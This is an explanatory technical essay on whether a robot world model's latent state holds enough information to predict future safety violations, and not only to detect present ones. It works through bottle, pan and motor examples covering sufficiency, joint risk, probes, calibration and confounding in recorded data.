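# When a latent state is sufficient to predict future safety violations

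## Safety predicates, latent states and sufficient statistics

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model of how actions change an environment. Engineers build world models mostly for robots and game-playing agents. The model compresses camera images or other sensor readings into a list of numbers called a latent state, then predicts how different actions would change those numbers. A robot's controller can use these predictions to test a plan before the robot moves.

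We would like a model to warn us when a plan is dangerous, but its latent state may lack the information needed to do so. For example, a latent state may contain enough information to tell whether liquid has spilled on the table, but not whether the next movement will spill it. Whether a latent state is sufficient to predict future safety violations is therefore a separate question from whether it registers present ones. Statistics, control theory and machine learning all address this question, using terms that only partly overlap.

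### The system, its history and the predicate

At each time step $t$, a robot's world is in some true state $s_t$, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as positions, speeds, temperatures and the contents of closed containers. The robot takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new true state, perhaps with some randomness. The robot's sensors give it only an observation $o_t$, such as an image, which depends on $s_t$ but usually omits part of it.

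This arrangement is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A full POMDP also has rewards, which matter little here. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present true state and the action. Observations lack this property. Lambrechts (2023) points out in *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future* that predictions of the next observation based on only the latest observation and action generally differ from those based on the whole record.

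That record is the history,

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The history is the only information the robot has. No compression of it can contain more about the world than the history itself, so the history is the natural standard for judging a compression.

A safety predicate $c$ is a yes-or-no condition on the true state $s$, with $c(s) = 1$ when the state is unsafe and $c(s) = 0$ otherwise. A violation is a time $t$ at which $c(s_t) = 1$. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses two such conditions in its experiments with a cooking robot: rice has spilled from a bottle, and a pan of wax has gone above 72 °C. An ordinary camera shows the spill clearly but is a poor guide to the wax's temperature. Both conditions are still functions of the true state, so overheated wax is a violation even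 if the image doesn't show that it is hot.

The predicate also concerns a single moment. Whether a spill will occur within the next ten steps is a different quantity, which depends on actions the robot has not yet chosen and often on chance.

### Encoder, latent dynamics and classifier

Histories grow without limit and images are large, so a world model uses an encoder $E$ to compress the history into a latent state of fixed size, $z_t = E(h_t)$. Its latent dynamics, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Applying the dynamics repeatedly predicts future latent states without new observations.

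Encoders differ considerably in how much of the history they use. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a recurrent model in simulation, which updates the previous latent with each new observation and can in principle carry information forward indefinitely. On a real robot arm, they used DINO-WM, which encodes images with a pretrained vision network and predicts from the last three frames, so it cannot use earlier events that left no trace in those frames.

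The encoder and dynamics model can be trained on recorded observations and actions without safety labels. Safe control also needs a safety classifier, a small network that takes the latent state $z$ and outputs a score $\ell(z)$, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues trained theirs on images from a task with an open bag of Skittles, labeling by hand the frames in which candy had visibly fallen out. Training pushed the scores of safe frames above a small positive margin and the scores of failure frames below the corresponding negative margin.

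Those labels describe the current frame, so the classifier learns to recognise a spill that has already happened. Forecasting a spill requires running the dynamics forward and applying the classifier to the result. If the latent lacks the detail that determines whether a spill will occur, the dynamics cannot predict it.

### How a latent safety filter works

A safety filter sits between a controller and the robot. The controller proposes an action, and the filter either lets it through or replaces it. A latent safety filter does this using only the latent state.

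Nakamura and colleagues built theirs on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure has become unavoidable. Their example is a bag that somebody yanks up by its closed end. For a moment no candy is on the table, and yet nothing the arm does now will keep it all in the bag. To find such states the method computes a value for each latent,

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

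where $z'$ is the next latent that the dynamics predict under action $a$. Leaving randomness aside, $V(z)$ is the worst safety score along the path ahead, provided that the robot picks the best actions available. A negative value means that the classifier sees a failure already or that the model predicts one whatever the robot does. For latents of several hundred numbers nobody can solve this equation exactly, so the team approximated $V$ by reinforcement learning, which here means trial and error inside the model's own predictions.

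At run time the filter goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current observation, with whatever memory the model has, into $z_t$.
2. The controller proposes an action, and the dynamics predict the next latent $\hat z_{t+1}$ under it.
3. If $V(\hat z_{t+1})$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the robot carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the robot carries out the action of a learned safety policy, trained to make the value as high as possible.

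In theory, $\epsilon = 0$ is enough. The team used 0.4 in simulated manipulation and 0.3 on the real arm. Practitioners often leave such a margin for numerical error and delay.

One simulated run shows how the classifier $\ell$ and the value function $V$ differ. An arm reaches for a green block between two red ones and must not knock the red ones over. In a recorded sequence of 28 steps, $\ell$ indicated failure only at the end, when the blocks lay flat, while $V$ turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent.

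For the tests with the real bag, Nakamura and colleagues paired the filter with a deliberately poor controller, which had learned from demonstrations with bags sealed on the inside. The controller spilled candy in about 73 per cent of 15 runs on its own and in about 26 per cent with the filter. In three of the four runs that still spilled, only one Skittle fell out. The samples are small, but the effect is large. The same filter failed with two kinds of M&M's bag, which move differently from the Skittles bags it had learned on. The team acknowledges that this sort of filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

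Kim and colleagues also describe model-predictive shielding, which does not use a value function. It runs a whole chunk of proposed actions through the latent dynamics, converts the classifier's scores into failure probabilities, and switches to a prepared fallback plan if the highest probability reaches a threshold.

The differences between these designs matter less here than their shared reliance on the latent. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) write a latent filter as a function that takes the latent and the proposed action and returns "accept" or "replace". Two true states with the same latent therefore get the same decision for every action. Suppose a bag sealed on the inside and an open one look alike and have the same latent. The filter must then allow the lift for both or forbid it for both. A better classifier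 or a more careful threshold won't help, because both are applied after the encoder has given the two bags the same latent.

### What a sufficient statistic is

About a century ago, statisticians settled a simpler version of the question of what a compression can leave out without loss. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the aim of statistics as the reduction of data, which means replacing many figures with a few that ideally contain all the relevant information. A statistic is any quantity computed from the data. Fisher called a statistic sufficient for an unknown parameter when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about that parameter.

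Kempthorne's (2016) lecture notes, *Sufficiency*, give the modern wording, which is more exact. Let the data $X$ have a distribution that depends on an unknown $\theta$. A statistic $T(X)$ is sufficient for $\theta$ if the distribution of $X$ given the value of $T(X)$ does not depend on $\theta$.

Suppose a coin with an unknown probability $\theta$ of heads is tossed ten times. Any particular sequence with seven heads has probability $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, and there are 120 such sequences. Given that there were seven heads, each of these sequences has probability 1/120, whether the coin is fair or badly loaded. The order of the tosses therefore gives no further information about $\theta$, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for $\theta$. Whether the first toss came up heads is also a statistic, but it is not sufficient, because the other nine tosses would add a lot of information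 about $\theta$.

A statistic is sufficient only for a particular quantity. The number of heads is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias but not for determining whether the last toss came up heads, which the full record shows. Sufficiency also depends on a model. The calculation above assumes independent tosses with one fixed bias; if the coin tended to repeat itself, the order would matter too. Kempthorne makes this point with samples from a normal distribution, where the part of the data that can be ignored if the model is correct is the part needed to check the model's assumptions.

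Sufficiency is attractive for control because of a theorem about decisions. Kempthorne shows that for any rule that uses the full data, there is a rule that uses only the sufficient statistic and has the same expected loss for every $\theta$. A similar result for safety filters would mean that a filter with a sufficient latent state could do as well as one with the entire history. The theorem does not directly apply to safety filters because it treats $\theta$ as fixed, like a coin's bias, whereas a robot makes a series of decisions in a world that its own actions keep changing.

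The idea underneath all this is conditional independence. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, for somebody who knows the third, learning one of them does not change the probabilities for the other:

$$P(A \mid B, C) = P(A \mid C).$$

Two thermometers in one room tend to rise and fall together, so one reading helps predict the other. Given the room's actual temperature, the two readings can be independent, because the only remaining variation is each thermometer's own error. In the coin example, if we treat the bias as random too, the bias and the order of the tosses are conditionally independent given the number of heads.

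In a world model, the history corresponds to the ten tosses, the latent state to the number of heads, and the future values of the safety predicate to the bias. Roughly, the latent state is sufficient if, given that state and the planned actions, the rest of the history doesn't change the probability of a later violation. The term "planned actions" needs a careful definition.

This target is narrower than most of those in the literature. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Keon Woo Kim (2026) sorts world models by what their latent states must be sufficient for, such as predicting observations, control or memory, and argues that a state can serve one purpose well while failing another. A latent state that is sufficient for predicting future spills can omit the pattern on the tablecloth, which a latent state for predicting the next image must keep. The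 belief state, which is the probability distribution over true states given the history, is sufficient for every predicate at once but may contain far more information than a single predicate requires.

### Probes

Researchers mostly use probes to find out what a trained latent state contains. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from the latent state while the encoder stays fixed. A linear probe is the simplest kind. Its output depends only on a weighted sum of the latent's numbers. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the safety label from their encoders' output, using recordings the encoders had not seen in training. They kept a tenth of the recordings to calibrate the probe's probabilities and another tenth for evaluation.

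High accuracy on held-out recordings is good evidence that the latent state contains the information, although a probe can also score well on imbalanced data by always predicting the more common label. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a larger probe might succeed where a linear one fails. Either result applies only to the label the probe was trained on, so a probe for "spilled" trained on present labels measures only whether the latent state encodes present spills.

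### The bottle example

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests an example small enough to calculate exactly. A robot arm held an opaque bottle in its gripper and made pouring motions above a plate. The bottle was empty in half of the training runs and held rice in the others. The camera could show grains on the plate but not the inside of the bottle.

In the simplified version, an opaque bottle is filled with liquid with probability 0.5 and otherwise empty. The robot has three actions. The probabilities are invented for the arithmetic.

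| Action | If the bottle is filled | If the bottle is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh | Reads "heavy" with probability 0.8, "light" with 0.2 | Reads "heavy" with probability 0.2, "light" with 0.8 |
| Tilt | Spills with probability 0.9 | Never spills |
| Hold | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

Weighing does not change the bottle. Errors in repeated weighings are conditionally independent given the contents. If a tilt does not spill a filled bottle, the bottle stays filled, and the next tilt again spills with probability 0.9. Spilled liquid stays spilled, whatever the robot does afterwards.

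The true state consists of the bottle's contents and whether there has been a spill. The safety predicate is "spilled", and the camera correctly shows its current value after every action. The camera never shows the contents. Before the first tilt, the only evidence about them is the scale readings, which are in the history whether or not the encoder keeps them.

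## Reading a predicate now and predicting it later

Two definitions distinguish a latent state that registers present violations from one that can predict later ones. Both compare the latent state $z_t$ with the history $h_t$ and use $c_t = c(s_t)$ for the value of the safety predicate at time $t$.

### The two definitions

A safety predicate is *decodable* from a latent state if there is some function $g$ with

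$$P(c_t = 1 \mid h_t) = g(z_t)$$

for every history that can occur. In words, the latent state gives the same probability that the world is unsafe now as the full history does. Often the history settles the question, as it does for a visible spill. The probability is then 0 or 1, and the latent state gives the value of the predicate itself. For a hidden condition such as overheated wax, the history may support only a probability of, say, 0.3. The predicate is still decodable if the latent state gives 0.3 as well.

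A latent state is *predictively sufficient over $n$ steps* if

$$P(c_{t+1}, \dots, c_{t+n} \mid h_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+n-1}) = P(c_{t+1}, \dots, c_{t+n} \mid z_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+n-1})$$

for every history and every sequence of $n$ actions. Each side stands for a list of $2^n$ probabilities, one for each pattern of safe and unsafe values. With $n = 2$ the patterns are safe both times, unsafe both times, unsafe only at the first time and unsafe only at the second.

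The right-hand side is an average over the histories that the encoder maps to $z_t$. The equation therefore holds for every history only if histories with the same latent state have the same future probabilities. One can refute sufficiency by finding two histories with the same latent state, and an action sequence that is riskier after one history than after the other.

The formula's actions are ones that somebody imposes on the robot, which differ from actions the robot happened to take in a recording. Suppose the operator who collected the data tilted only bottles he knew were empty. Tilts in the recording then never spill anything, but a tilt imposed on a randomly chosen bottle still spills with probability 0.45.

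The definition follows predictive state representations, an older approach that describes a system's state by the probable outcomes of experiments on it. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) calls these experiments tests and treats their actions as interventions, for the reason just given. In *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013), a test is a sequence of future actions and observations, and a set of predictions is a sufficient statistic if it fixes the probabilities of all tests. Sufficiency for one safety predicate is a weaker requirement, since it concerns only that predicate's values. As in the 2013 work, the actions here are fixed in advance, so the definition doesn't cover a robot that looks at the scale before deciding whether to tilt.

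A latent state that is sufficient over ten steps is also sufficient over three, since the probabilities for three steps follow from those for ten, but a latent state that is sufficient over fewer steps may not be sufficient over more. For example, suppose a pan on a hotplate warms by one degree per step and becomes unsafe above 72 °C. At both 40 °C and 65 °C, it will certainly be safe one step from now, so a latent state doesn't need to distinguish these temperatures to predict safety over one step. Over ten steps, it does need to distinguish them, because the pan overheats if it starts at 65 °C but not if it starts at 40 °C.

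### A latent state that decodes perfectly and predicts poorly

Suppose the robot weighs the opaque bottle once and then considers a tilt. The bottle was filled with probability 0.5, and the scale is right with probability 0.8. After a heavy reading, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{filled} \mid \text{heavy}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

A tilt spills a filled bottle with probability 0.9. If the bottle is filled with probability 0.8, the probability of a spill is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. After a light reading, the bottle is filled with probability 0.2, so the probability of a spill is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.

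Now take an encoder that stores only "spilled" or "not spilled". The predicate is decodable without error. But both readings lead to the latent state "not spilled", and half of the bottles give each reading, so the best forecast from this latent state is

$$0.5 \times 0.72 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.45.$$

The latent state is not predictively sufficient even over one step. A filter that uses only the latent state and rejects actions with a spill probability above 0.5 would let the robot tilt every bottle, including the heavy ones, of which 72 in 100 would spill. If we lower the limit to 0.3, the filter rejects every tilt, including tilts of light bottles that a filter with access to the history would allow. More weighing doesn't help, because the latent state remains "not spilled" even after two heavy readings, when the spill probability given the history is about 0.85.

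The figure of 0.45 also depends on which histories share the latent state. If the robot has already tilted an unweighed bottle once and nothing came out, the bottle is probably empty, and another tilt has only about a 0.08 chance of spilling. That history also ends in "not spilled", so it has the same latent state. Adding such runs to the data would lower the average forecast for this state, but the risk for a bottle with a heavy reading would stay at 0.72.

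### Sufficient for the future but not for the present

A latent state can be sufficient to predict future violations without being sufficient to detect a current one, if the current violation has no effect on what happens later.

Suppose a robot is unsafe when its motor draws more current than its limit allows. Spikes above the limit occur with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the robot does and whatever happened before, and an ammeter records every spike. An encoder can throw away the entire history and still be predictively sufficient over any number of steps, because nothing in the history changes the chance of later spikes. But the predicate isn't decodable from the latent state. The history includes the ammeter's present reading, so the probability of a spike now is 0 or 1 given the history, but 0.1 given the empty latent state.

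This matters for filters that roll a latent state forward and then apply a classifier to the result. In the motor example, the classifier cannot detect the violation from the latent state at any future step, even though the risk is a simple function of the current latent state and the planned actions. Such a filter therefore needs both a latent state that is sufficient now and a predicate that is decodable at the future times. Adding the present value $c_t$ to the list of values in the definition would make decodability part of sufficiency, but keeping the two properties separate makes it easier to say which one an encoder lacks. Most violations that worry roboticists leave a trace, such as spilled rice, but brief contact with a person or a moment of excessive speed may not.

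Engineers who model machines as sequences of discrete events make a similar distinction but reach a different result. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) defines a system as diagnosable if an observer can always detect a fault within a finite number of steps after it occurs. A system is predictable if the observer can raise an alarm before every fault and every alarm is followed by a fault within a finite number of steps. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025), which calls predictability "prognosability", notes that it implies diagnosability. This is because, after an alarm, the observer can wait a fixed number of steps and be sure that the fault has happened.

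The motor doesn't contradict this result. Its spikes are random, so nobody can raise a reliable alarm before one, and the system is not predictable in the engineers' sense. Predictive sufficiency requires only that the latent state give the same probability of a violation as the history does, even if that probability is 0.1, which is too low for a reliable alarm.

### Why the probabilities must be joint

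The definition of sufficiency uses the joint distribution of the next $n$ predicate values because a robot can predict the correct risk at each step of a plan and still miscalculate the risk of the whole plan.

Suppose two pans have faulty thermostats. One thermostat is stuck either on or off, and the other alternates between on and off. Nobody can tell which state either thermostat starts in. Each pan is too hot whenever its thermostat is on.

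| Outcome over two steps | Stuck thermostat | Alternating thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at both times | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe at the first time only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe at the second time only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safe at both times | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any violation | 0.5 | 1 |

Each pan is unsafe with probability 0.5 at each of the two times. If an encoder maps the two histories to one latent state, that state still gives the correct probability of a violation at either time. But the probability of at least one violation is 0.5 for the stuck thermostat and 1 for the alternating one, and the shared latent state does not preserve this difference.

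Research on decisions under uncertainty makes the same point. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) describes two coins that have the same 50:50 prediction for a single flip and can be distinguished only by the joint prediction for two flips. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that accurate predictions of single outcomes are not enough for good decisions in a combinatorial problem, a sequential prediction problem and a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

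In control theory, a joint or mission-wide chance constraint requires a system to stay safe along its whole path with high probability. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes how the traditional approach avoids working with the joint distribution by using Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at the separate steps. The probability of any violation is also at least as large as the largest single-step probability. For the two pans, these bounds are 1 and 0.5, and each thermostat's probability of any violation equals one of them, so no formula that uses only the step-by-step probabilities could give a narrower range.

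Planners for robot arms still have to choose some approximation. According to *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020), most methods compute a collision probability at a series of points along the path, then either add these probabilities or combine them by multiplication. Adding them treats the collisions as mutually exclusive, and multiplying treats them as independent. For the pans, assuming independence gives a risk of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, which is too high for one pan and too low for the other. The spread is larger on longer plans. With a risk of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the sum is 1, independence gives about 0.63, and the true risk could be as low as 0.01 if the violations always occur together.

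The model-predictive shielding of Kim and colleagues uses the highest failure probability in a predicted sequence, which is the lower limit on the chance of any violation. This is harmless for spills because a spill is permanent, so the probability at the last step already includes any earlier spill. If the robot tilts the bottle twice after a heavy reading, the probability of "spilled" is 0.72 after one tilt and 0.792 after two, and 0.792 is also the chance of any violation. For a condition that can come and go, such as the temperature of the pan with the alternating thermostat, the highest single-step probability can badly understate the risk.

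### Two places to lose information

A predictively sufficient latent state can still give poor predictions. Without the scale, the robot's history before the first tilt contains nothing about the contents of the bottle. The history and the latent state "not spilled" therefore both give a spill probability of 0.45, so the latent state is sufficient. If an engineer adds the scale without changing the encoder, the same latent state becomes insufficient, although its forecasts are exactly as good as before.

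Information about the future gets lost in two places. The sensors pass only part of the true state into the history, and the encoder keeps only part of that history. For the bottle, we can measure both losses by the average squared error of the best spill forecast, counting a spill as 1 and no spill as 0.

| What the forecaster has | Best forecast for a tilt | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
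| True state | 0.9 if filled, 0 if empty | 0.045 |
| History with one scale reading | 0.72 if heavy, 0.18 if light | 0.175 |
| Latent state "not spilled" | 0.45 | 0.248 |

The error of 0.045 comes from chance, since even a filled bottle sometimes doesn't spill. The limits of the scale add 0.130, and the encoder adds 0.073. An encoder that kept the scale reading would remove only the 0.073. In this example, a better scale would reduce the error more than a better latent state would, provided that the encoder kept the scale's readings.

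Mootz and colleagues prove more generally that if two true states produce the same observation, every encoder maps them to the same latent state. A second encoder that reads the observation directly can recover information the first one dropped, but only if the observation contained it. The same argument applies to whole histories for an encoder with memory. If a filled and an empty bottle have produced identical records, such an encoder cannot learn to tell them apart.

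The two losses look alike from the outside. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety problems in world models, uses the term state aliasing for any case in which the internal state fails to distinguish different physical situations. Its list of causes includes insufficient observations, compression that removed a critical feature, and failure to integrate the history correctly. These causes need very different remedies, so it helps to identify the cause before adding a sensor or retraining the model.

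The survey also says that a model fails when its stated confidence does not match how often or how badly its predictions go wrong, not merely when it is uncertain. This is a sensible way to judge a forecast, but it doesn't detect what the encoder has lost. A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 45 per cent probability happen 45 per cent of the time. The constant forecast of 0.45 is perfectly calibrated, because 45 per cent of tilts spill.

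Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux studied this blind spot in *Beyond calibration* (2022). In one example, a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60 per cent of whom have cancer. The group could still consist of one part in which everybody has it and another in which only 20 per cent do. The paper divides the error of a probabilistic forecast into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. The grouping loss arises when cases with different true probabilities get the same score. For the bottle, the calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is the encoder's 0.073, and the irreducible loss is 0.175. The irreducible loss is what remains unavoidable for somebody who has only the classifier's input. If that input is the history, this loss includes the 0.130 that a better scale could have reduced.

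Recalibrating the output therefore can't make an insufficient latent state sufficient. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) draws the same conclusion about classifiers in general and describes the true probability given all the available information as both calibrated and sufficient. Perez-Lebel and his co-authors offer a way to detect part of the loss. They split the cases that share a score into groups by some other feature and compare how often the event happens in each group. If we split the bottles by scale reading, we find spills in 72 per cent of one group and 18 per cent of the other, which reveals the whole grouping loss, but on a real robot somebody first has to think of the right feature.

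Even a latent state that loses no information doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Sufficiency means that the right probabilities can be computed from the latent state, but the learned dynamics may still compute the wrong ones.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues name two problems. An *estimation gap* exists when observations don't show whether the robot is violating a safety constraint now, as with a camera pointed at hot wax. A *prediction gap* exists when the robot can observe failures once they happen but can't reliably predict them from the available observations, as with rice in an opaque bottle.

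In many cases, an estimation gap occurs with a predicate that isn't decodable, and a prediction gap occurs with a latent state that isn't predictively sufficient. But these pairings don't always hold, as four small cases show.

| Situation and latent state | Gap | Decodable? | Predictively sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle without a scale, before any tilt; latent keeps "spilled or not" | Prediction gap | Yes | Yes |
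| Bottle with a perfect scale, before any tilt; latent keeps "spilled or not" | None | Yes | No |
| Pan with a hidden temperature; latent keeps the exact probabilities of all true states | Estimation gap | Yes | Yes |
| Motor with random current spikes and an ammeter; latent keeps nothing | Prediction gap | No | Yes |

The mismatch arises mainly because the measures use different standards of comparison. Both gaps measure what the observations reveal about the world, so they mostly reflect information lost between the true state and the history. Decodability and sufficiency compare the latent state with the history, so they reflect information lost in the encoder. In the row with the perfect scale, weighing the bottle and then tilting it leaves no gap in the observations beyond the randomness of the pour, so the rest of the loss occurs in the encoder.

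In their conclusion, however, Kim and colleagues describe the gaps as properties of latent states rather than of the observations. When there is a prediction gap, they write, latent states "can detect failures but not predict their onset." The difference hardly matters for their cooking robot, because the cameras could not see the decisive quantity in either task and the encoder had little to discard. It matters for a robot with good sensors and an encoder that discards needed information, which would have a gap by the latent-state definition but not by the observation-based one.

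Their terms also sort the cases by whether present failures are observable, so no robot can have both gaps for the same constraint. But a latent state can easily lose information about both the present and the future. In the wax task, which they chose to show an estimation gap, the camera-only model also wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating. To address the estimation gap, the team trained a camera-only model to reconstruct infrared images as well. Its encoded images still contained little information about present overheating, yet its predictions of future overheating improved markedly. They could not tell whether the gain came from a better latent state or from better dynamics.

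The gaps are still useful as a first diagnosis because they direct attention to the sensors, and no later stage can make up for what the sensors miss.

### Whether a good enough probe settles the matter

An engineer might find all this too fussy and argue that if a probe trained on the latent state recovers the safety label on new recordings with 99 per cent accuracy, the state contains the information.

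She is right, or nearly right, about the present label. But a probe for "spilled" would score 100 per cent on the same latent state that supports a forecast of only 0.45.

She could instead train the probe on future labels, such as whether a tilt will cause a spill. This is a better test, but the score is hard to interpret alone. The best possible probe on the latent state "not spilled" always predicts "no spill" and is right in 55 per cent of cases. The best predictor given a history with one scale reading is right in 77 per cent. An accuracy of 55 per cent might mean that the encoder dropped information or that the sensors never recorded it. Only a comparison with a predictor that uses the full history can show which, and even that comparison covers only the actions in the data.

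Her best reply is to probe for the complete true state. If a probe could recover it exactly, the latent state would determine the position, speed and contents of every object, so it would be sufficient for any predicate over any number of steps. This is logically correct, but in practice the recovery is never exact, and *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows how much can go wrong in the part that the probe misses.

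To measure latent rollout consistency, the model first predicts the latent state some number of steps ahead from a list of actions, without seeing any new observations. This prediction is then compared with the latent state that the encoder produces from the observations that actually followed. One set of trials on CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it, used the true state as the latent state and added noise only to the dynamics. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, while rollout consistency and the controller's performance both fell. Another set kept the dynamics exact and put small errors in the encoder. Probe scores stayed high, but rollout consistency collapsed because the errors grew with each predicted step.

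Those faults were artificial, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained three existing world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on CartPole and two other simple simulated tasks. Probes recovered positions well, with errors mostly 0 to 7 per cent as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled data. Errors for velocities were higher, at 3 to 22 per cent, and were much larger for models that learned from images than for models that received the true state as input. On CartPole, the image-based predictions drifted from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

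The pattern closely fits the distinction between present and future violations. A cart's position determines whether it has run off the end of its track, but predicting whether it is about to also requires its velocity, which a single image doesn't show. A probe for the present violation could therefore do very well on a latent state that encodes positions precisely and velocities poorly. The tasks are very small, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require a latent state to preserve the entire true state, which is more than one safety predicate needs. A model could fail that standard and still predict a particular violation well. But they deliberately chose easy tasks, and there is little reason to expect models to encode velocities better in a more complex scene, such as a cluttered kitchen.

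Probe scores can also be almost useless for choosing between models. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several versions of LeWM on PushT, a simulated pushing task. A linear probe for the true state had an $R^2$ of 0.90 (where 1 is perfect) on both the original model and the best new version, but the original completed the task in 49 per cent of attempts and the new version in 93 per cent. These figures measure task success rather than safety, and a planner can fail even when the latent state contains the information it needs, for example because distances between latent states mislead its search.

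## What "under all action sequences" requires

Predictive sufficiency requires correct probabilities for every sequence of $n$ actions. The bottle example has three actions and ten steps, which gives 59,049 sequences. A recording usually contains only a few of them, and the operator chose those deliberately. A latent state can therefore do well on all the recorded data and still fail on the action that a safety filter most needs to evaluate.

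### Habitual actions and rare ones

Suppose an operator weighs each bottle once, then always tilts it if the scale reads "light" and holds it if the scale reads "heavy". The encoder again keeps only "spilled" or "not spilled". In the recordings, tilts spill with probability 0.18 and holds never spill. Once the action is known, the scale reading adds nothing to the forecast, because every tilt follows a light reading and every hold follows a heavy one. On this data, the latent state and the action predict spills exactly as well as the full history and the action.

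Now a different controller proposes to tilt a bottle after a heavy reading. Given the history, the spill probability is 0.72. A model trained on the recordings predicts 0.18, because the latent state is the same for heavy and light bottles and the operator tilted only light ones in the recordings. More recordings of the same operator would not reveal the error.

*AID* (Aryan, 2026), a theoretical framework for modelling the data centres that run AI systems, treats forecast sufficiency and controlled-state sufficiency as separate goals. Forecast sufficiency requires a state to preserve the information that matters for prediction under the policy that produced the data, while controlled-state sufficiency requires this for every policy in a declared class. Randomly splitting one operator's recordings into training and test data can test forecasts only under that operator's policy.

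Trained world models have a similar weakness. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained several models on expert recordings of four simulated tasks and tested them on eight variants with different goals. In one task, Push-T, the expert pushes a block to a target, so when the agent is far from the block, the recorded action usually moves the agent closer. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to avoid the block. Each position and each action in the variants was familiar from training, but many combinations of the two were rare.

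The team also kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's goal left little choice of action. In the extreme case, a model can fit such data without using the action, because the expert's action can be predicted from the state. Nam and colleagues caution that low sensitivity to the action doesn't prove a prediction wrong. But a filter has to compare actions, and a model that doesn't use them would assign the same risk to a careful movement and a reckless one.

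Some of the models in these experiments received the true task state instead of images, so a poor encoder could not have caused their errors. They still planned well when the agent only had to move through free space, as in Avoid-T. They got worse on every variant that required precise contact with objects, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. These tests measured task success rather than safety, but many of the accidents that a robot's filter has to prevent involve contact.

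### Conditioning on an action and intervening with it

The operator's recordings understate the risk of tilting because the bottle's contents are a confounder, something that affects both the choice of action and the outcome. The contents affect the scale reading, which determines the action, and they also affect whether a tilt spills. In any recorded tilt, the bottle was therefore probably empty.

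Let $r$ be the scale reading. The spill rate among recorded tilts is

$$P(\text{spill} \mid \text{tilt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{tilt})\,P(\text{spill} \mid r, \text{tilt}) = 1 \times 0.18 + 0 \times 0.72 = 0.18.$$

This is conditioning: we select the cases in which a tilt happened. Intervening means making the robot tilt whatever the scale reads, written $\mathrm{do}(\text{tilt})$:

$$P(\text{spill} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{tilt})) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{spill} \mid r, \text{tilt}) = 0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.72 = 0.45.$$

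The formulas differ only in how much weight they give each reading. A controller that always tilts would spill at two and a half times the rate estimated from the recordings. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the same effect for variables missing from a dataset, where selecting the cases with a given action also changes the distribution of the missing variable.

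Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly earns -0.5, and running away earns nothing. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" earns 0.25 on average. But if the agent has mostly hugged teddy bears and run from grizzlies, the average reward for this plan in its records is close to 1. If the agent could also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a planner that relied on these records would choose the forest, even though the best behaviour there earns only 0.5 on average.

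The agent saw which bear it met, but the model predicts the reward from only the starting state and the list of actions. As Rezende and colleagues explain, any information the policy uses but the model lacks acts as a confounder. An encoder that drops the scale reading can therefore introduce confounding even though the recording contained everything the operator used.

Multi-step predictions can have this problem even if they start from a sufficient latent state. Some models predict the result of a sequence of actions without generating the observations in between. The operator chose his later actions after seeing those observations, so the observations become confounders. If such a model is trained on his recordings, the forecast it makes for "weigh, then tilt" before the weighing is 0.18, but the correct value is 0.45.

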